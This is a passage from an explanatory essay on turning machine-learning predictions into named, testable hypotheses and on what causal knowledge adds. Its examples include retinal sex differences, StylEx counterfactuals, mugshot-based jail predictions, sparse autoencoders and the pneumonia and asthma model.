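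They first trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. Both scores are far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues had reported, but Poplin's training set was several hundred times larger.

The researchers next looked for ideas in two kinds of picture. Saliency maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. The other pictures came from a program that altered a photograph step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The more "male" versions developed thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. In the more "female" versions, the disc faded. The researchers used these pictures only as inspiration for 14 specific predictions they could measure, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in men".

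They then measured all 14 in 100 photographs that the network had never processed, and chose nine of the 14 for a final test on 400 more. The table gives the effect size for each of these nine. Effect size is the difference between the averages for men and women, divided by the typical spread within each group.

| Prediction | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 new photographs | Held up |
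|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessels cover more of the whole retina in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
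| Larger vessel-free zone around the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | No |
| Vessels cover more of the lower quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | No |

Every effect shrank. This is normal when researchers choose the most promising results from a small sample, because luck has inflated some of those results. The optic disc seemed to be one of the clearest differences in the first 100 photographs, and the team would have reported it without the last phase.

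Three of the five results that held up overlap, since the number of branches, the number of branching points and the total length all describe a denser tree of vessels. The differences are also small. An effect size of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. The published probabilities fit one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests and the same correction for nine comparisons, total length and coverage of the upper quarter would no longer be statistically significant.

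The darker area around the disc is more convincing because it agrees with Yamashita's measurements from another country. The men in that study had less green and blue light in the area and about the same amount of red. The Canadian team measured brightness in grey-scale copies of their photographs, and the usual conversion to grey gives green the most weight, so less green would make the area look darker.

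This procedure tests whether the pattern is real, not whether the model uses it. Delavari and colleagues didn't add branches to a photograph or darken the area around the disc to see whether the network's answer changed, so their network may rely on other differences that accompany these. They also acknowledge that someone else might draw up a different list from the same pictures. Other studies had pointed to the macula, for instance, but it was not one of the team's main themes.

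### Can people learn to see it?

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could use the new descriptions. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of a man's retina and a woman's retina side by side and tried to pick out the man's. Next came about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short illustrated presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Participants then completed another 100 trials without feedback.

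| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about the level of guessing. The ophthalmologists improved by an average of 14 percentage points, which was 2.63 times the typical spread between participants' scores (d = 2.63). This standardised improvement is very large by the standards of psychology, but it is that large because the scores were close together. The trained doctors still chose wrongly in about a third of the pairs.

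The share of correct choices between a random man and a random woman equals the AUC, so after training people had an AUC of about 0.66, roughly the same as the small network that had inspired the hypotheses. The researchers take this as a sign that people had learned what could be learned from the network. That conclusion may be too strong, because no comparison group practised with feedback without seeing the descriptions. Some participants may have picked up other clues during the 50 practice pairs.

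Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of telling male chicks from female ones, which professionals take years to learn. After researchers found a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices did about as well as the professionals. On this view, the feature is hard to find but easy to learn to use.

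The other attempt to teach people to recognise sex in the retina was less successful. Dieck and colleagues put a tutorial online about the angle between two of the veins that leave the optic disc, followed by 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, slightly better than chance. Part of the gap between the two results is due to the format, because judging one photograph is harder than comparing two. If people's impressions of men's and women's retinas follow bell curves of equal width, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs. The rest of the gap may be because the quiz concentrated on one feature.

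### A hypothesis still waiting for its test

The same team then looked for differences that might matter to patients. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), they trained networks to tell men from women among people with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the vessels of the retina. They chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar, because a network might otherwise have used differences in these to predict sex. A network first trained on everyday photographs reached an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to recognise sex in healthy eyes reached 0.75.

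In healthy eyes, saliency maps highlighted much the same areas for both sexes. In diseased eyes, they highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women with the disease may be at greater risk of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and men at greater risk of the proliferative form, in which new vessels grow.

This is only the second of the four phases. A bright macula on the map shows that the area helped the network to answer "female", but not that the area was swollen or that it swells more often in women. The team says this and calls for further research. A direct test, which would not need a network, would be to follow men and women with diabetes and count how many in each group develop each complication.

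### Changing one attribute at a time

Saliency maps leave people to guess which attribute of the optic disc matters. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* addresses this with StylEx, a program that redraws an image with more or less of a single attribute.

StylEx contains an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a generator, which turns the list back into an image. During training, the generated image has to look like the original, and the classifier has to give both images nearly the same output. Without this second requirement, the generator could produce a realistic eye but leave out a subtle detail that the classifier depends on.

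After training, the researchers raise and lower each number in turn, regenerate the image and record how the classifier's output changes. They keep the numbers that most often shift the predicted probability by more than 0.15, and drop any that push it up in some images and down in others. This leaves a short list of attributes, with pairs of images that differ in only one of them.

A computer can find these attributes but can't name them, so the researchers showed the images to a panel that included an eye doctor or a radiologist, engineers and social scientists. The doctors described what was changing, and the whole panel then discussed why it might be associated with the category. The table gives examples from eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays.

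| Attribute | Prediction it raises | Panel's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Pale spokes in the lens | Cataract | A known sign of cataract |
| Wider veins in the retina | Smoking | A known association |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | A confounder, probably sex |
| Thinner pale ring around the cornea | High blood sugar | Selection of patients |
| Paler edge of the eyelid | High blood sugar | Perhaps changes in the oil glands |
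| More visible vessels in the choroid | Male sex | Perhaps eye length or pigmentation in this dataset |

The first two help check the method. Doctors use the spokes to recognise one type of cataract, so if StylEx had missed them, there would be little reason to trust it on the less familiar attributes.

Eyeliner predicts low haemoglobin because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eyeliner. A heat map would have highlighted the edge of the eyelid, which a doctor might have mistaken for a sign of anaemia in the skin. The generated images clearly show that the attribute is make-up.

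The ring around the cornea is more puzzling because the classifier associated a thicker ring with lower blood sugar, although the ring usually thickens with age and blood sugar also tends to rise. The panel noticed that the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which sends its sickest patients elsewhere for treatment, so the older people who remain are unusually healthy. If the panel is right, the classifier learned a pattern created by these referrals and would make errors on patients from another source.

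The panel also considered social causes that a group of doctors might have overlooked. An X-ray's exposure made a classifier more likely to label a chest X-ray "abnormal", though the paper is inconsistent about whether darker or lighter images had this effect. The panel suggested that staff often X-ray very ill inpatients in bed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. More conspicuous bones made the prediction that a patient was Black more likely. The panel warned against assuming a biological difference between races, because bone density also depends on nutrition and on where and how people live.

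The attribute for sex in the retina is encouraging for a different reason. Two teams using different methods found much the same visible difference and disagree only about its cause. Yamashita's team measured colours by hand in young Japanese volunteers and found that men's retinas look redder because the choroidal vessels are easier to see. The other team varied the numbers in an image generator trained on the retinas of British volunteers, and describes its result as the reverse of what earlier work on the choroid had suggested.

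StylEx tests the model directly, because changing an attribute in the image changes the model's output. It doesn't establish that the attribute is associated with the category in new patients, and the researchers stress that they did not design it to find causes. In some cases, the experts could see something changing in the images but could not describe it, so the feature remained unnamed. Changing a number too much can also produce an image of an eye that doesn't look real.

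One number may also control several things. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, point out that generators of this type often mix traits of the patient with the type of camera or the lighting. They instead use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They add noise to a photograph of a healthy retina, then remove it in many small steps. At each step, a classifier shifts the image towards "diabetic retinopathy", and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

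Experts could not tell these images from real photographs of the retina, though they did better than chance with a different kind of scan. They could also confirm that the added lesions made sense, because doctors know what diabetic retinopathy looks like, but nobody could make the same check for sex. The method also changes everything the classifier needs at once, so people would still have to separate the differences themselves, whereas StylEx separates them automatically.

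### Faces and jailing decisions

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used generated images in a similar way in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), but the category they studied was a human decision. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict this decision from the defendant's mugshot. The pixels alone accounted for up to half of the variation in judges' decisions that was predictable from the available data.

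To find out what in the face mattered, the economists generated pairs of faces that looked like the same person but had very different predicted chances of jail. They showed the pairs to ordinary people and asked them to describe the difference. People mostly described how well-groomed the person looked. The economists then generated new pairs with the same grooming, and people mentioned how full or heavy the face was. Other people rated real mugshots for both features. Judges jailed defendants less often if they looked well-groomed or had heavy faces, and neither race nor the facial traits that psychologists had already studied accounted for this.

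The two names cover only part of what the network found in the faces. They also don't explain why the judges decided as they did. A judge may react to an untidy appearance or to something else about defendants who look untidy, such as how they behave in court.

Carlson's more general reservation about such methods, in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), is that researchers choose which suggestions to test, so they may, perhaps without realising it, favour those that appeal to them or have already looked promising in the data. Carlson would rather have a computer list a very large number of candidate features and test all of them, which is now possible for text.

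### Finding and naming features in text

A language model turns a piece of text into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that hold a lot of information about what the text means. But the individual numbers are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of features that are easier to name.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explain how it works. Let x be the list of numbers for one text. The autoencoder converts x into a longer list z, which may have tens of thousands of entries, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

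x̂ = Wz + b

Each column of W is a direction, and each entry of z determines how much of that direction to add. The vector b is a constant. Training minimises

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises nonzero entries of z, and a larger λ makes this penalty stronger. (Many newer versions drop the second part and instead set all but the largest few entries to zero.) The autoencoder therefore has to represent each text with a few features from a very large set. For a headline about cats at a protest, a good solution is to have one feature for cats and another for protests, because both are also useful for other headlines. A single feature for "cats at protests" would take up an entry but almost never be used.

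*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Rajiv Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates hypotheses by naming predictive features. Suppose a news site wants to know what makes people click on a headline. The researchers train an autoencoder on the headlines and select the features that best predict clicks. They then show a language model some headlines in which a selected feature is strong and some in which it is absent, and ask what the headlines with the strong feature have in common. The answer might be "mentions protests or acts of dissent".

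The researchers then test the name rather than the feature. A language model reads headlines not used in the earlier steps and marks each one that fits the name, and the researchers check whether those marks predict clicks. This matters because people will remember and use the name. A feature may predict well even if its name is too broad or inaccurate, but such a name fails the test. On real collections of text, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods.

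Peng and colleagues give examples of the features that such autoencoders find in speeches to the US Congress, including criticism of Congress for doing nothing, tax cuts for the wealthy, and people named Katie or Kathryn. Anyone can understand the last feature, but if it predicted the speaker's party, few people could say why.

Sparse autoencoders have had a mixed reception. In one comparison across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the original numbers. In another comparison, asking a language model to mention something worked better than turning up the matching feature. After results like these, a team at Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority.

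Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks somebody had already chosen the concept. An autoencoder should be expected to do worse there, because z is an imperfect copy of x and can't contain more information about basketball players than x does. Its advantage is producing a list of concepts when nobody knows which one to ask about. Movva co-wrote both papers, so their reply isn't neutral, but the distinction is sound. A researcher who already suspects that surprise attracts clicks can test that without an autoencoder.

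Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher did not think of it, though people may find it familiar once they hear it. The method is limited to features that can be described in words, because a language model has to name them. It would give a vague or wrong name to a pattern like the faint speckles in photographs of cats and dogs, and that name would probably fail on new data.

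### Too many tests, and features that change from run to run

If none of 10,000 features had anything to do with clicks, about 500 would still pass a test at the 5% level by luck. Demanding a very small chance of even one false discovery would remove them, but also many real discoveries. Carlson instead has the researcher set a number k and keep the chance of k or more false discoveries below 5%. Another version limits the share of false discoveries in the final list. Carlson proves that these guarantees hold approximately in large samples, even when there are far more features than texts. A language model then names only the features that pass. Applied to three published economics studies, the procedure reproduced some findings, refined others and added new ones.

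Another objection is that the features may be accidents of training. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting numbers can learn different features from the same texts, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several narrow features in a larger one. If a "protests" feature appears in one run but not in the next, treating it as a discovery may seem odd.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a core of features stays the same despite the variation. In their theory, a language model's numbers are built from a fixed but very large set of basic features. A small autoencoder has room only for the most common ones, and a larger one adds rarer ones, so most features of a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. When they trained autoencoders of many sizes, about 70% of the features in those with roughly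 4,000 entries had a match in all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000 entries. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. With principal component analysis, an older way of breaking up such data, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

This is good evidence that many features are not accidents, but at every size about 30% have no match. This instability may matter less for hypothesis generation than it seems, because a name that predicts clicks on new headlines does so whichever run suggested it. However, a feature missing from one run may still be important, and a researcher who trains many autoencoders and reports only the most attractive result is again selecting by luck.

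### A name without a reason

A good name allows people to recognise a feature without the classifier, measure it in other cases and ask new questions about it. For example, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 measurements of the retina into a score from 0 (typical of men) to 1 (typical of women). The score identifies the sex of people over 40 with 80.4% accuracy. The best networks are much more accurate, so some of what they use has no name yet.

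The score has provided clues to the cause. Among both men and women, those with more masculine scores tend to have longer eyes. In children, such measurements predicted sex with 56% accuracy at an average age of 8.5 and 73% at 11.5. Puberty typically begins between those ages, so the researchers suggest that sex hormones may help shape the retina.

The 2026 study of 1,653 residents of a Japanese island examined how the score relates to smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes, which are all more common in men. Women with high blood pressure had more feminine scores than other women (0.68 against 0.63), and so did women with diabetes (0.74 against 0.64), although only 27 women had diabetes. If a feminine score reflects higher levels of female hormones, this is surprising, because those hormones seem to protect against both conditions. One possible explanation is that women with high hormone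 levels stay healthy until menopause and lose their protection afterwards. This fits the finding that the differences appeared only in women over 50, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. When they analysed sex, age, smoking and both diseases together, only sex was significantly related to the score.

An eye doctor can now point to the redder colour and wider vessel angles that are more common in men's retinas, and teach a beginner to look for them. No one yet knows why men and women differ in these ways.

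## What does a causal or mechanistic account add to a reliable prediction?

A network can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina even though no one knows why men's and women's retinas differ. Whether this matters depends on how people use the prediction. If they apply it to more cases like the ones the network learned from, a good test is enough. If they apply it where conditions have changed, they also need to know something about where the pattern comes from. To choose an action, such as sending a patient home, they need to know what will happen if they take it.

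### The same rule in other places

The first section described 1,000 people, half of them with lung cancer. A feature was present in 400 of the 500 ill people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so the rule "feature present, so ill" was right 85% of the time. If the next 1,000 people come from the same population and researchers collect their data in the same way, the rule will be right about 85% of the time, give or take two percentage points. Knowing why the feature goes with the disease would not change any of the rule's predictions for these people.

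If conditions change, the result depends on where the feature comes from.

| Source of the feature | What changes | Ill people with the feature | Healthy people with the feature | Accuracy | Share of people with the feature who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Nothing | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 85% | 89% |
| How one hospital collected its images | The images come from another hospital | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 50% | 50% |
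| The disease causes it | Only a tenth of people are ill | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 89% | 47% |
| It causes the disease | Only a tenth of people have it | 89 of 253 | 11 of 747 | 83% | 89% |

Suppose a rule predicts illness from a mark that staff at one hospital put mostly on the X-rays of ill patients. Staff at another hospital may mark the X-rays of ill and healthy patients equally often, and the rule would then do no better than chance.

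If the feature is a substance that tumours release into the blood, it can work elsewhere. It may still be present in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. But where the disease is rarer, a positive result means a lower chance of cancer, as the first section showed. If only a tenth of people are ill, the chance is 47% instead of 89%. The rule's accuracy nevertheless rises to 89%, because the rule is right about most healthy people and there are now more of them. Calling everybody healthy would be right 90% of the time. A doctor who knows that the disease causes the feature can correct for the difference by keeping the 80% and 10% and recalculating the chance of cancer with the local share of ill people.

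If the feature is smoking, the doctor should instead keep the risks of illness for smokers and nonsmokers, which were 89% and 18% in the original table. These risks can stay the same where smoking is rarer. Among 1,000 people with only 100 smokers, 89 smokers and 164 nonsmokers would then be ill. Only 35% of the ill people would be smokers, so the rule would miss most of them, and its AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.67.

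Any of these numbers could be different in another place or time. The risk for smokers would be different in a town where many people worked with asbestos, which also causes lung cancer. Carrying a box of matches predicted cancer only because smokers carried them, so it would stop predicting cancer if smokers switched to lighters.

Fokoué presents a theorem that a classifier can perform well in every environment only if it relies on causes of the category. But the proof assumes that any feature with the same relationship to the category in every environment is a cause. The blood substance is a counterexample because it doesn't cause cancer but predicts it equally well in all hospitals that have the same share of ill patients and measure the substance in the same way.

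The same problem affects a training method that Fokoué recommends, invariant risk minimisation. It uses data from several hospitals and favours features for which the same classifier works best at every hospital. This would tend to exclude the mark on the X-rays. But it could also exclude the blood substance if the hospitals had different shares of ill patients, since the best estimate of the chance that a person with the substance is ill would be 89% at one hospital and 47% at another.

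### Observing a feature and changing it

A prediction for someone who happens to have a feature can differ from a prediction for someone who has been given it. Fokoué expresses this difference in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the chance of Y among cases where we observe that X = x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the chance of Y if somebody sets X to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had.

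Observations alone do not generally reveal the second probability. They can do so if researchers have measured all the confounders, which we can write as Z:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The sum runs over all values of Z. In the example with the matches, Z is smoking. Of the 1,000 people, 540 smoked, and 89% of them were ill whether or not they carried matches. Of the 460 who did not smoke, 4% were ill. If somebody confiscated everyone's matches, the share of ill people would be

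0.89 × 0.54 + 0.04 × 0.46 = 0.50

If everyone's matches were taken away, half of the people would still be ill, although only 18% of those who already carried no matches were ill. The 18% is the right prediction for a stranger who carries no matches, but not for a policy of taking matches away.

We could do this calculation only because we knew that smoking was the one confounder. Nobody has a complete list of confounders for an unexplained predictive feature. An experiment could also show whether matches cause illness. If researchers took matches away from people chosen at random, smokers would be about equally common in the groups with and without matches, and any remaining difference in illness would be due to the matches.

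### Asthma and pneumonia

Hospitals usually act on a prediction by changing a patient's treatment, not by changing the feature used to make the prediction. This can be dangerous even when the prediction is correct, as a project from the mid-1990s showed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped that hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and also be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

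Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death, as described in the first section. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

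The prediction was right but a bad guide to action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die in intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. The old records contain only the 5% rate because hospitals sent all the patients with asthma to intensive care. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk for the next such patient, as long as hospitals keep doing this. If a hospital sends the patient home because the predicted risk is only 5%, the risk rises to 25%.

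The hospital needs to know how likely a patient with asthma would be to die if treated at home, written P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). Its records include no cases that could be used to estimate this. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, and a held-out test wouldn't either, because the test patients with asthma also went to intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, patients with asthma have a lower risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

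The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by retraining without that feature, but they had no easy way to find other problems like it. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially careful treatment and so appear to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct the pattern by changing a single weight.

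About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up separate scores:

total = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a score for a pair of features. A fixed formula converts the total into a probability of death. Doctors can look at each curve and delete or redraw it. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, two patterns the earlier team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they say someone would have to investigate this.

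Deleting the curve for asthma makes the model safer but not correct. In the invented example, the model would then treat patients with asthma like everyone else and predict a risk of about 11%, still far below the 25% they would face at home. The right number would have to come from doctors' knowledge or from an experiment, and sending such patients home to find out would be unethical.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model a good one for health insurers, although it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how patients will do under the care they normally receive, which is what the model predicts.

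The researchers could recognise the danger without a detailed mechanism because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse and that hospitals send patients with asthma to intensive care. People may not know even this much about an unexplained predictive feature. Suppose that a faint texture in an X-ray predicted survival. It might come from a mild form of pneumonia or from the portable scanner in the intensive care unit. Doctors could safely send patients home in the first case but not in the second, even though the classifier's prediction would be the same.

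### Can a good record replace an explanation?

An experiment can reveal such a danger without explaining it. If hospitals randomly assigned patients to treatment guided by the model or to the usual treatment, a large enough trial would show extra deaths among patients with asthma. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge models by results like these. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) classifies London's position as a form of reliabilism, the view that people may rely on a method because of its record, even if they cannot explain how it works.

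London compares machine learning with medicine, where doctors often find that a treatment works before they learn why. They used aspirin against pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because their theory of how the disease spread implied that this would stop it returning. Trials later showed that patients survived as long after smaller operations. London would therefore evaluate a model like any other medical intervention, preferably in a randomised trial that measures patients' health as well as the model's accuracy.

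Grote replies that a model's record transfers less well than a drug's. Doctors often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice if the trial included all the relevant groups of patients (though philosophers dispute how far this is true). A model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the camera, patients or labels are different. For example, one model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert eye doctors during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. The staff there could at least see that something was wrong, whereas a classifier that relied on a hospital's side markers would keep giving confident answers after the markers stopped predicting anything.

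The comparison with aspirin is therefore weaker than it looks. Nobody knew how aspirin worked, but people had good reason to think it worked through the body, and bodies differ much less between hospitals than cameras do. People may not know whether an unexplained feature in an image comes from the body or the camera. Hospitals can partly make up for this by testing a model on their own patients and repeating the test whenever equipment or procedures change. London also calls for empirical testing and regulation, so Grote's objection mainly affects how often hospitals need new evidence.

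Grote also discusses a version of reliabilism by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma. They would base trust in a model on validation, tests of its robustness, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Grote finds the list sensible but too vague, because it sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor one could count as reliable. Relying on expert knowledge also brings back some of the causal knowledge that reliabilists hoped to do without, since much of what a medical expert knows is about causes.

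### Evidence that some mechanism exists

*Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (Williamson, 2019) gives a precise version of a thesis from *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007). Before treating something as a cause, researchers normally have to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for possible confounders, and that some mechanism links the two and can account for the correlation. A mechanism may be a set of parts whose organised activity produces something, as when the heart pumps blood, or a process that carries a signal from one place to another, as when a pacemaker's pulse travels along a wire.

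Williamson asks for evidence of a mechanism because a correlation can have many explanations besides causation. He lists several that the first section did not cover. Staff may treat people with the feature differently, as they did people with asthma, or measure their outcomes differently. Two quantities may rise over the same years for unrelated reasons, as diagnoses of coeliac disease and the spread of HIV did. Two measurements may also partly record the same thing.

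Two decisions by the International Agency for Research on Cancer fit this thesis. The largest study of mobile phones and a large Swedish study both found a correlation between the longest call times and certain cancers. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and left open whether phones cause cancer. In 2002, the agency had only limited evidence from studies of people that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Some years later, the evidence from those studies had hardly improved, but there was now strong evidence of how the acid acts in the body, and the agency accepted that it causes cancer.

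Jeremy Howick, a critic of the thesis, objects that doctors accepted aspirin and general anaesthesia without knowing their mechanisms. Williamson answers that researchers only have to show that a mechanism exists, not how it works. Clinical studies can sometimes do this by themselves. If many good, independent studies find a large effect in the same direction, and researchers can rule out bias, chance and any other explanation, some mechanism must be responsible. Williamson adds that studies rarely meet all these conditions.

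This answer brings the thesis close to London's position, because a strong enough set of trials would satisfy both. The two still differ on evidence from outside trials, such as laboratory experiments. Williamson thinks such evidence can outweigh a trial, and uses a deliberately absurd example by Leonard Leibovici. In a randomised trial, patients had shorter hospital stays if someone prayed for them, although the prayers took place four to ten years after the patients were ill. Anyone who looked only at the trial's design would have to accept the result, but most people reject it because nothing in science allows a prayer to affect the past.

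Established science ruled out a mechanism in that case, whereas for the retina nobody has identified one. Nothing in biology makes it surprising that men's and women's retinas differ, and sex very probably affects the retina or the way it appears in photographs. A person's sex is settled at conception, before there is a retina, so the retina cannot influence it. It is also hard to think of anything that would influence both. The way patients were selected might create a difference in one group, but researchers have found differences in photographs from Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan.

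The thesis applies only to claims about causes. A person who uses a classifier to sort retinal photographs by sex, in a population like the one it was tested on, makes no causal claim and so does not need to meet the thesis's requirements.

### From a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, considers whether people can learn about the world from a model they do not understand. She begins with a model anyone can understand, in which the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule allows every coin to have a majority of neighbours of the other kind.

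The model is perfectly transparent, but at first it showed only how segregation might arise. It couldn't explain segregation in real cities until years later, when researchers found evidence that such preferences affect where people live. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" because it leaves the link between a model and the world in doubt. Studying the model more closely would not have reduced this uncertainty.

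She then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to understand. One identifies melanoma, a type of skin cancer, from photographs. Its link uncertainty is low because doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma. The network can therefore help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for patients with light skin, who supplied most of the training images.

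Another network, Deep Patient, predicts future diseases from medical records. It did poorly at predicting diabetes without complications, and its developers suggested this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups. If so, its predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, as well as on signs of disease. They can reveal correlations that deserve further study, but they don't explain why people become ill.

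Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the last network on photographs from dating websites. Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it picked out the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan objects that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Other evidence also counts against the theory. The predictions may be accurate, but they do not show what causes sexual orientation.

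Sullivan concludes that how much people can learn from each network depends on the evidence around it, not on how hard it is to understand. In later work, Sullivan describes opacity as largely an external problem of connecting a model to what it represents. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions this account and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without representing what produces it.

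The three examples support Sullivan's view that transparency is not enough, but they are less convincing as evidence that opacity does little harm. Before the melanoma network was trained, doctors already knew that the relevant information was in the mole's appearance, and much of their understanding comes from dermatology. But researchers have to identify an unexplained predictive feature before they can gather evidence about it. Nobody could investigate why men's retinas are redder until somebody had noticed the colour. Sullivan accepts that people need a rough idea of what a network relies on and thinks that saliency maps can provide it, though the maps of the retina showed only where to look.

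Strong evidence about causes may still leave people puzzled, as the first section noted. Selbst and Barocas use the example of human behaviour, which depends on mood, sleep, food and many other things. They argue that the only advantage of a causal model in such cases would be more reliable predictions. This leaves out its value for action. A doctor who knew from trials that a drug worked could use it to help patients, however strange the reason seemed. (Why people find some causal stories satisfying is a question for psychology.)

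### Mechanisms in the world and in the model

"Mechanism" can also refer to what happens inside a network. Researchers can sometimes trace a circuit, a group of units and connections that together carry out part of a calculation. Suppose they traced the complete circuit that a network used to predict sex from retinal photographs. One group of units might respond to redness around the optic disc and another to the angles of the blood vessels, and a later unit might combine their signals into a score for "male". They could check this account by switching off the units for redness and seeing whether the score changed as expected.

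This would be a mechanism by Williamson's definition, because the organised activity of the units produces the output. It would explain why the network produced the label "male", but not why men's retinas are redder. To find that out, researchers would have to study eyes, for example by checking whether the layer of blood vessels behind the retina is thinner in eyes with redder retinas, as Yamashita and colleagues suggested.

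A correct prediction depends on both how the photograph is produced and how the network classifies it. Sex affects the eye, the eye and the camera together determine the photograph, and the network turns the photograph into an answer, which is the only step the circuit covers.

Knowing one of these mechanisms is not enough to work out the other. In Sullivan's programming example, a computer can find the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by updating a running product or by using a procedure that repeatedly calls itself. Both methods give the same answer. Similarly, two networks could use the same redness through quite different circuits. Conversely, the same rule about lung cancer can hold because of quite different causes, as the first section showed.

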